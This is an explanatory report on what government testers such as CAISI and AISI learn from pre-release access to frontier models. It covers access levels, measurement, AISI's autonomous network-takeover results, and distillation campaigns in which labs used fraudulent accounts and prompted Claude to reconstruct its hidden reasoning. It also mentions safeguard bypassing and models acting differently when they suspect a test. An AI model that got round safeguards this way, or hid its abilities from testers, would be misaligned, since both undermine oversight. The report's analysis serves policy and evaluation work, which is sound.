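# What a government evaluator learns from pre-release access to a frontier model

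## Which governments test unreleased models, and what access they get

In pre-release testing, an AI developer lets an outside evaluator, which may be a company, a non-profit or a government, examine a model before customers can use it. This mostly happens with frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Among governments, the United States and the United Kingdom have the best-documented programmes. Both work by agreement with developers and look for abilities that bear on national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.

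Some of what a government learns from testing an unreleased model would also be useful to a competitor. A competitor could get this information through a leak or theft, or directly if the testing government is a rival of the developer's home country. How much an evaluator can learn depends on which parts of the model it can see or alter.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. It repeats this step thousands of times to write a long answer.

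The raw scores are called logits. To turn them into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The natural logarithm of a probability is called a log-probability (about −0.07 for the first token). The temperature setting makes the choice among tokens more predictable or more varied. Most customers see only the tokens that the software picked. Someone who also sees the scores gets far more information per question, because they learn how close the other candidates came at every step.

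The scores come from the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures the error with a formula (the loss function) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient is the set of numbers that gives those directions. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a question into an answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Ordinary customers send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, without access to the weights.

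Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions and answers from one field. Usually the customer sends the examples to the developer's servers, where the training happens and the altered weights remain.

Developers use additional training to make a model refuse harmful requests, and they add filters, or classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. Together with monitoring, these are the model's safeguards. A helpful-only model is a version without the refusal training. Evaluators want it because a model that refuses a request may or may not be able to carry it out. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide this text from customers or show them a summary.

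### The American and British testers

The American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Carvao 2025). Its current name follows an order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. Most accounts of its testing predate that order and call it CAISI.

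CAISI gets its access through agreements with individual developers. The government announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five major laboratories, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

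NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May agreements, gives the fullest official description of what these companies provide. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover testing after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives CAISI feedback.

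For anyone deciding whether to grant access, that announcement shows that knowledge from a test can spread well beyond the office that signed the agreement. Learning where a company stands is also one aim of the agreements, since NIST lists among their purposes a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and of the international competition in AI. The announcement leaves out where a model runs during a classified test. The government may hold the weights if the model runs on its own machines, but it has only a privileged customer's access if the model runs on the developer's.

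The centre also evaluates foreign models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit includes leading unclassified evaluations of American systems and assessing adversaries' systems. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with downloadable weights in June 2026, and NIST lists an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model with downloadable weights. The centre can therefore compare an unreleased American model with its Chinese competitors, which few people outside the developer could do before release.

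Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025 and has been building up its testing team since November 2023. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under the old name, describes its methods. AISI chose systems likely to match or surpass the best then available, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. Its staff ran automated question sets, gave models multi-step tasks such as breaking into a practice computer system, and had specialists probe them by hand. Some studies compared people working with an AI system against people using existing tools such as internet search.

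Much of the work was elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and training to get a model to show the most it can do. AISI's methods included fine-tuning, scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it) and bypassing safeguards. The institute acknowledged that it was still far from being able to claim it had found the limit of a model's abilities. It also thought the science was too new for a test to certify a system as safe. AISI saw one advantage for state testers over private ones, which is that they can use sensitive information about threats when designing tests.

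By October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing models for three years, in partnership with industry and its American counterpart. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose mandatory requirements on developers. Companies give the institute's testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, and this early access has been disputed.

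### The voluntary US framework of August 2026

Since the summer of 2026, the United States has had another route to unreleased models, through its security agencies. It stems from Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security officials build a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers to give it access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", a group meant to include operators of critical infrastructure.

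The same article objects that one official both sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. That would improve the quality of the judgement and increase the number of institutions that handle the results.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework under the order. The tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government invites companies to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Two weeks later, *AISN #79*, a newsletter of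 the Center for AI Safety, described the secrecy as a White House decision (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

A government request can determine who uses a model first, and for how long, even when complying is legally voluntary. Before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. The public launch came on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their hacking abilities.

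On 29 September the president and the heads of several AI companies signed another voluntary pact. It includes independent audits, and the president also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The audits could give another group of outsiders early knowledge of new models, depending on who the auditors are and what they see. Because the August framework is secret, NIST's May 2026 announcement is better evidence of what developers hand over than anything the White House has said since.

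### Three levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a view of the model's inner workings, and developers and evaluators long lacked a common vocabulary for the range. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time, which a developer can grant independently, and then combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Other schemes include a matrix of access and risk from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

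| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: questions and answers before release, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, the full chain of thought, filters switched on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choice, direct access to the filters |
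| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | Tool configurations and settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, data used in safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

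The lowest level, AL1, gives an evaluator much more access than a customer gets. A paying user of a released model is normally subject to its safeguards and sees a shortened chain of thought or none. An AL1 evaluator can question a version that does not refuse, and read its full reasoning. The level's official description is "minimal information", yet it includes the architecture of the filters and the logic behind refusals, which Charnock and colleagues rank as "substantial" in their separate scale for information. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal about how the safeguards work without access to the model's internals.

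Fine-tuning causes the most confusion. In this scheme, training the model on one's own data is grey-box access, the same level as seeing log-probabilities. Fine-tuning counts as white-box only if the evaluator can choose the loss function, and so redefine what the training rewards. The paper is not fully consistent, because its short definition of white-box access also mentions the ability to fine-tune, but its detailed list and its access levels both use the loss function as the dividing line. A developer who agrees to "grey-box access" may therefore be agreeing to let an evaluator change how the model behaves.

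A developer can give an evaluator white-box access while keeping the weights on its own servers. The evaluator can request activations and gradients through an API or work on the developer's premises, and the developer can log each request and end the arrangement when it likes. Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights goes beyond AL3 and removes that control. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

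The access that governments get falls partly under AL1 and partly under AL2. The versions with weakened safeguards that CAISI receives belong to AL1. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given CAISI and AISI several versions of their filters, with details of the design, known weaknesses and the scores that the filters assign, and some of that belongs to AL2. The paper acknowledges that it relies on public documents, so classified or unannounced arrangements could go further. It judges that every frontier developer could provide AL2 access, and that doing so is unlikely to pose significant security risks given safeguards such as restricted interfaces and non-disclosure agreements. That judgement concerns evaluators in general and does not carry over to a hostile state, which would not feel bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

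### How long a test lasts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate for most evaluations. Its signatories undertake to give external evaluators adequate access, information and time. In 2025, evaluators got much less time than that. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, they put the time that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo received at less than a week. They found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

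AISI's early plans give an idea of what fits into such a window. The AI Security Institute divided its tests into tiers:

- light, automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- standard tests, with some manual work to draw out abilities and find new attacks, which take one to two weeks;
- elevated tests, with full teams of specialists and sometimes studies on human volunteers, which can take several weeks.

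A week is enough for the automated tests and perhaps a hurried version of the standard ones. In that time, evaluators tend to find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new methods or repeat a test that failed. Twenty business days, or four weeks, leaves time for some of the deeper work. The American order's 30-day maximum is about as long. During a longer test, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

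### Marginal gain and head start

An evaluator with a week's access can collect thousands of answers, a set of scores and perhaps a few ways round the safeguards. The test adds less than this to what a rival could learn, because most frontier models go on sale soon afterwards. The rival can then buy answers, measure the model's abilities and attack its safeguards without the evaluator's help. The developer usually publishes its own test results too.

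Two measures correct for this. Marginal gain is what a rival learns from testing access beyond what it could learn anyway. Head start is the time between learning something in a test and the moment the rival could have learned it otherwise. Suppose that testing begins four weeks before release:

| What the evaluator learns | Marginal gain | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| A score that the developer publishes on release day | Nothing lasting; only earlier knowledge | Up to four weeks |
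| Answers to ordinary questions | Little, since customers can buy similar answers | Up to four weeks |
| The full chain of thought, which customers never see | Potentially all of it | Lasts until a leak, or until the rival can produce the same thing itself |
| A safeguard weakness that the developer repairs before release | Small, unless the same method works elsewhere | Of little use for that weakness |

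These are the right measures for deciding whether to refuse or narrow a test. Doing so prevents only the marginal gain, because the rest reaches the rival regardless. Any safety benefit from the test should therefore be weighed against the marginal gain alone. Time needs its own measure because much of this knowledge loses value over time. Knowing that a competitor's model can do something new is most useful while there is still time to react, and of little use once the model is on sale.

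Both quantities depend on who the rival is. A state whose own laboratories are close to the frontier may already know most of what a test could show. A state that lags far behind might have more to learn but lack the computing power or staff to use it. If trusted partners already have a model, a rival may be able to learn about it from one of them, so the government's test adds less. Nobody can observe what a rival would have learned otherwise, so any estimate of either quantity is a judgement, better given as a range than as a single figure.

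The length of a test affects the marginal gain and the head start differently. Extra weeks let an evaluator test more thoroughly, which can raise the marginal gain. If those weeks come from an earlier start, they also lengthen the head start on everything the evaluator learns, including facts it learns on the first morning. If the developer never releases the model, as may happen with some of those CAISI has tested, there is no launch to end the head start.

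## Capability levels and release dates

An evaluator first learns how capable a model is. The evaluator can also learn how fast the developer's models are improving, roughly when the new one will launch, and whether AI can now do something nobody has seen it do before. A rival would use each piece of information differently, and a launch makes some of it public much sooner than the rest.

### How testers measure capability

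Most tests are sets of tasks with clear criteria for success. Capture-the-flag challenges are a common format in cybersecurity. The tester hides a "flag" in a target computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. A program can check the result. Open-ended questions are harder to mark. The AI Security Institute has a language model grade the answers against a rubric written by specialists, and calibrates that grader using scores from human experts.

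A model generates tokens partly at random, so it may solve a task on one try and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task. They also decide which tools the model gets, such as internet access, and how many tokens it may use. These choices can greatly change the score.

To interpret a score, testers need something to compare it with. AISI runs its tests on people, either experts or novices depending on the threat, and on models that are already public. The comparison is fair only if testers work equally hard to get the best out of each model. A model they have just received may look weaker than it is beside an older one they have studied for months. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their prompts on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

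Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test single skills. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together. AISI measures how often the model reaches the end of a range and how many steps it completes on average.

### How precise a score is

If a model tries 200 tasks once each and solves 100, its success rate is 50%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 7 points. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rate, it would extend about 3 points each way.

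Comparing two models is harder, because both scores contain error. If each model's score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% margin of error of about 10. A new model that scores 55% where its predecessor scored 50% may be no better. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the margin, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

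Repeating attempts helps less than adding tasks. If every task were a coin toss for the model, five attempts at each of 200 tasks would be as informative as 1,000 separate tasks. If the model always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest, repetition would add nothing, because all the uncertainty would come from which tasks the tester chose. Real task sets fall in between.

With 200 tasks, a tester can easily tell a model that scores 50% from one that scores 70%, but cannot reliably rank models a few points apart. The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the tasks and real work, and AISI has found that performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another. It also does not account for testers failing to draw out the model's full ability, or for the model behaving differently because it suspected a test. Because testers can miss some of a model's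 ability, a score is often best read as a minimum.

### AISI's hacking results in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for several of the year's strongest models. In April it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that the testers allowed 100 million tokens and that performance was still rising at that limit.

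In May, AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this checkpoint did better on The Last Ones and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plan a way in. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

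| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 73% success |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
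| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved in no attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs |

The figure of 12 runs comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also gives the quickest time, 5 hours 18 minutes, and an estimated computing cost of $50 for that run. The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

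Ten or twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and twelve in twelve are compatible with any rate above about 74%. The cyber range is also now too easy to show a difference between the two Astra models. Even so, AISI has good evidence for its main finding, that these models can take over a fairly well-secured simulated network without human help.

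### The level a model has reached

A rival laboratory that learned such a result early would know what its next model has to beat. It could launch at once, before the comparison turns unfavourable, or hold its model back for more training. A rival government would learn how far its country's developers lag, and whether the model is worth the effort of stealing. It would also learn which kinds of network an attacker with this model could break into, and could start repairing its own. The cost of an attack matters as well as the success rate, because an attack that costs $50 can be repeated against thousands of targets.

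Friendly governments also use the information for defence. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that progress in frontier models changes how all organisations should calculate risk.

For ordinary abilities, such as mathematics or programming, the head start ends at launch or within days. Knowledge of dangerous abilities can stay private for longer. Customers get the model with its safeguards on, so they cannot simply repeat the Zero Energy test, and AISI cautions that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. A rival that has not bypassed the safeguards or built an equally able model can learn the result only if the tester or the developer publishes it.

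American policy on publishing such results seems to have tightened in 2026. On 10 June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a press report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The press report cited several people familiar with the matter. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still appeared on 23 July, with results for a Chinese model on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

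In August, however, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports, and by 8 November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The order may have covered American models but not Chinese ones, or the halt may have widened over the summer. Either would be consistent with the July publication, and the evidence does not show which happened.

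Testing access becomes more valuable to a rival when CAISI publishes less, because a spy may obtain secret results that the launch never reveals. The risk of a leak also depends on how many people see the results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

### Knowing that something is possible

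Sometimes the most useful finding is that an ability exists at all. Before a model broke into a network like Zero Energy, a laboratory could reasonably doubt that current methods would ever produce a model that could. Another developer's success removes that doubt, even if the laboratory learns nothing about how it was achieved.

The value of this knowledge depends on how doubtful the rival was. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it worked. A laboratory that gives it a 20% chance of success expects a return of $6 million and doesn't fund it. If a competitor's success raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return rises to $15 million and the project becomes worthwhile. A laboratory that already gave it a 90% chance would have started anyway. Governments face the same calculation when they choose which research programmes to fund.

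This is also the hardest knowledge to keep secret, because it can be passed on in a single sentence. At launch it becomes public as soon as a customer sees the ability or the developer announces it. Withholding the model does not necessarily keep the knowledge secret. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, yet AISI announced in April that a model could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The head start lasts only while the developer withholds the model and everyone who tested it stays quiet, and even then it ends when a rival reaches the same capability independently.

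### How fast models are improving

To estimate a rate of progress, a tester needs at least two models, or two checkpoints of one model. AISI's results on The Last Ones rose from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten within about a month. That rise could be due to chance, because two equally able models, each with a 45% chance of success, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed, and this is further evidence that the improvement was real. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did. The improvement there is beyond doubt, but its size is unclear because success rates can't go below zero or above 100%.

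A laboratory could use the rate of improvement to estimate the time and computing power it needs to catch up. A government could use it to decide when to buy chips, tighten export controls or open negotiations. The rate stays useful after the tested model launches because it helps predict models that do not exist yet. Anyone can learn part of it by comparing a company's released models, but this does not reveal why the models improved or show the checkpoints in between, which could indicate whether ability was still climbing when training stopped.

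The most detailed public attempt to measure one company's rate comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. METR studied how Anthropic carries out research, so its access differed from that of a government testing a model before release. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for more than eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

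METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement with an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They also relayed METR's warning that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not to messier work.

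If eleven weeks inside the company leave that much uncertainty, a government tester with a week and two checkpoints will have only a rough idea of the rate and will know even less about what drives it.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reported that the redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions.

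Anthropic therefore accepted that competitors would learn how fast it was progressing, but withheld much of the evidence that could help them match it. It had treated Mythos Preview similarly. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and called the details "research-sensitive".

The redactions show what Anthropic believes would help a competitor, but they don't demonstrate that it would. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and may have had other reasons to keep forecasts and bottlenecks private. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it may have held back some criticism in its account.

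A companion document suggests that inside access can change the estimate itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, Chan and Huamani wrote. The difference between METR's estimate and the public one is a marginal gain in the strict sense, but it came from internal data that a test of a finished model would not supply.

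### When a model will appear

When a developer submits a model for testing, a launch is probably near. Testing windows are short, so an evaluator can often estimate the launch date to within a few weeks before running any tasks. The estimate can be wrong, because the developer may postpone the launch or cancel it after a bad result.

Advance knowledge of a release date is valuable until launch day. A rival laboratory could use it to bring its own launch forward, or to cut prices just before customers have a reason to switch. A rival government could time an announcement or a new export rule around the release. Someone with no interest in AI could trade on the date, since Google and Microsoft both submit models to CAISI and have listed shares.

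On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

An unnamed senior American official said the White House made the request to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners, and because the developers are "American companies". The official described the approach as existing policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the request came amid White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

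The request mattered more for models without a general launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A British tester denied pre-release access to models like these loses the early look and any special versions, but can study the public product afterwards. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to a set of American organisations. Because that model had no general launch, there was no date on which AISI's disadvantage would end.

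On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed the report and described the reversal as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The story gave no official reason, and representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond. American officials may have finished their own tests, decided that British access carried little risk, or given way to an ally.

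The first stated reason is defence. If a new model can break into networks, the country that tests it first has more time to repair its own networks before others can use the model or learn from it. Judging by press reports, the United States thought this head start worth keeping even over Britain for about two and a half weeks after the request became public, although it had worked with Britain's institute on the Kimi K3 assessment in July.

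## Outputs that could train a rival's model

To produce a score, an evaluator has the model write thousands of answers. Anyone who keeps those answers can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They also distil each other's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

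A government evaluator could pass its transcripts to laboratories in its own country. How much those laboratories would gain depends on how much they could collect anyway by posing as customers, and several Chinese companies seem to have collected a great deal that way.

### Two ways to distil a model

The simpler way needs only text. The rival collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them one token at a time. The loss depends on the probability that the student gave, at each position, to the token that the teacher wrote:

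loss = −Σₜ ln qₜ(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, qₜ(yₜ) is the probability the student assigns to that token, and the sum runs over the whole text. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

In the older way, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities:

loss = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

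The second sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, where pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability and qₜ(v) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the student gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. If the teacher writes the first token, the text-based loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Swapping the student's second and third probabilities would not change that loss, so this example would not correct a student that had them in the wrong order. The matching loss would rise from about 0.17 to 0.19. A student trained only on text has to learn the order from many similar passages, because the teacher picks the third token less than 2% of the time.

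Developers can give the small probabilities more weight by raising the temperature of both models. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%.

Customers can't use the matching method on a model behind an API, because developers don't expose the information it needs. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and adds that what people now call distillation is mostly training on text. An evaluator at access level AL2 does see log-probabilities, which also contain clues to the model's size. Even then, the developer may return scores for only the few most likely tokens, and the rival has to line up the two models' vocabularies before using the scores, because different companies' models usually divide text into different tokens.

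In a newer variant, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it, which corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report gives a score of 74.4% on a mathematics competition for this variant, against 55.0% for training on the teacher's own text. But the rival needs access to the teacher throughout the student's training, which is hard to arrange during a few weeks of testing on someone else's servers.

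### Which outputs are most useful

A test produces several kinds of output, and customers can buy some of them.

| Output | Use in training | What a customer gets | What an evaluator can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Examples to imitate | The same, after launch | The same, before launch |
| Raw chain of thought | Shows each step towards the answer | A summary or nothing | The full text, from AL1 |
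| Tool-use records | Show how to plan, act and recover from errors | The calls that the customer's own software carries out | The calls and the reasoning between them |
| Grades given by the model | Pick out good answers, or reward the student in training | The same, after launch | The same, before launch |
| Log-probabilities | Allow the student to match the teacher's probabilities | Few or none | From AL2 |
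| Answers to harmful requests | Train abilities that safeguards normally block | Refusals, unless a jailbreak works | Answers from a helpful-only model, from AL1 |

The chain of thought is probably the most valuable output for training a rival's model. A student model that sees only the final answer to a hard problem learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one, but if it also sees the reasoning, it can learn to predict every step. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillers work around the API to obtain this reasoning, and that their data would be very hard to train on without it.

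It is unclear how much raw reasoning distillers were getting. In July 2026 Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they had obtained full reasoning chains, records of agents at work or token probabilities. In October, however, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That comparison implies that distillers had been extracting some kind of reasoning, but they may have had reconstructions, which need not match the original reasoning that an evaluator with AL1 access gets.

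Tool-use records matter more now that developers sell models as agents that carry out long tasks. A customer who connects a model to a terminal can log every command it sends, but not the hidden reasoning between commands. In a hacking test, the evaluator's record shows the model's failed attempts, its diagnosis of what went wrong and its change of plan.

Like any customer, a rival can buy a strong model's grades for the work of a model it is training, then use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Lambert doubts that this adds much, because such grading is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it at scale.

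American security agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the data is less useful for training. A developer can't do this to an evaluator without spoiling the test, which gives the evaluator another advantage.

### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, is the most detailed public account of distillation by competitors. It accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

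| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading against rubrics; answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |

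DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest. Customers can't see Claude's hidden chain of thought, so DeepSeek produced a substitute by prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The grading tasks used Claude as a source of rewards for training another model.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So a rival that obtained ordinary answers from a pre-release test would have a head start until about a day after launch.

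Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders can't check this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. The exchange counts cover only the traffic it noticed on its own models.

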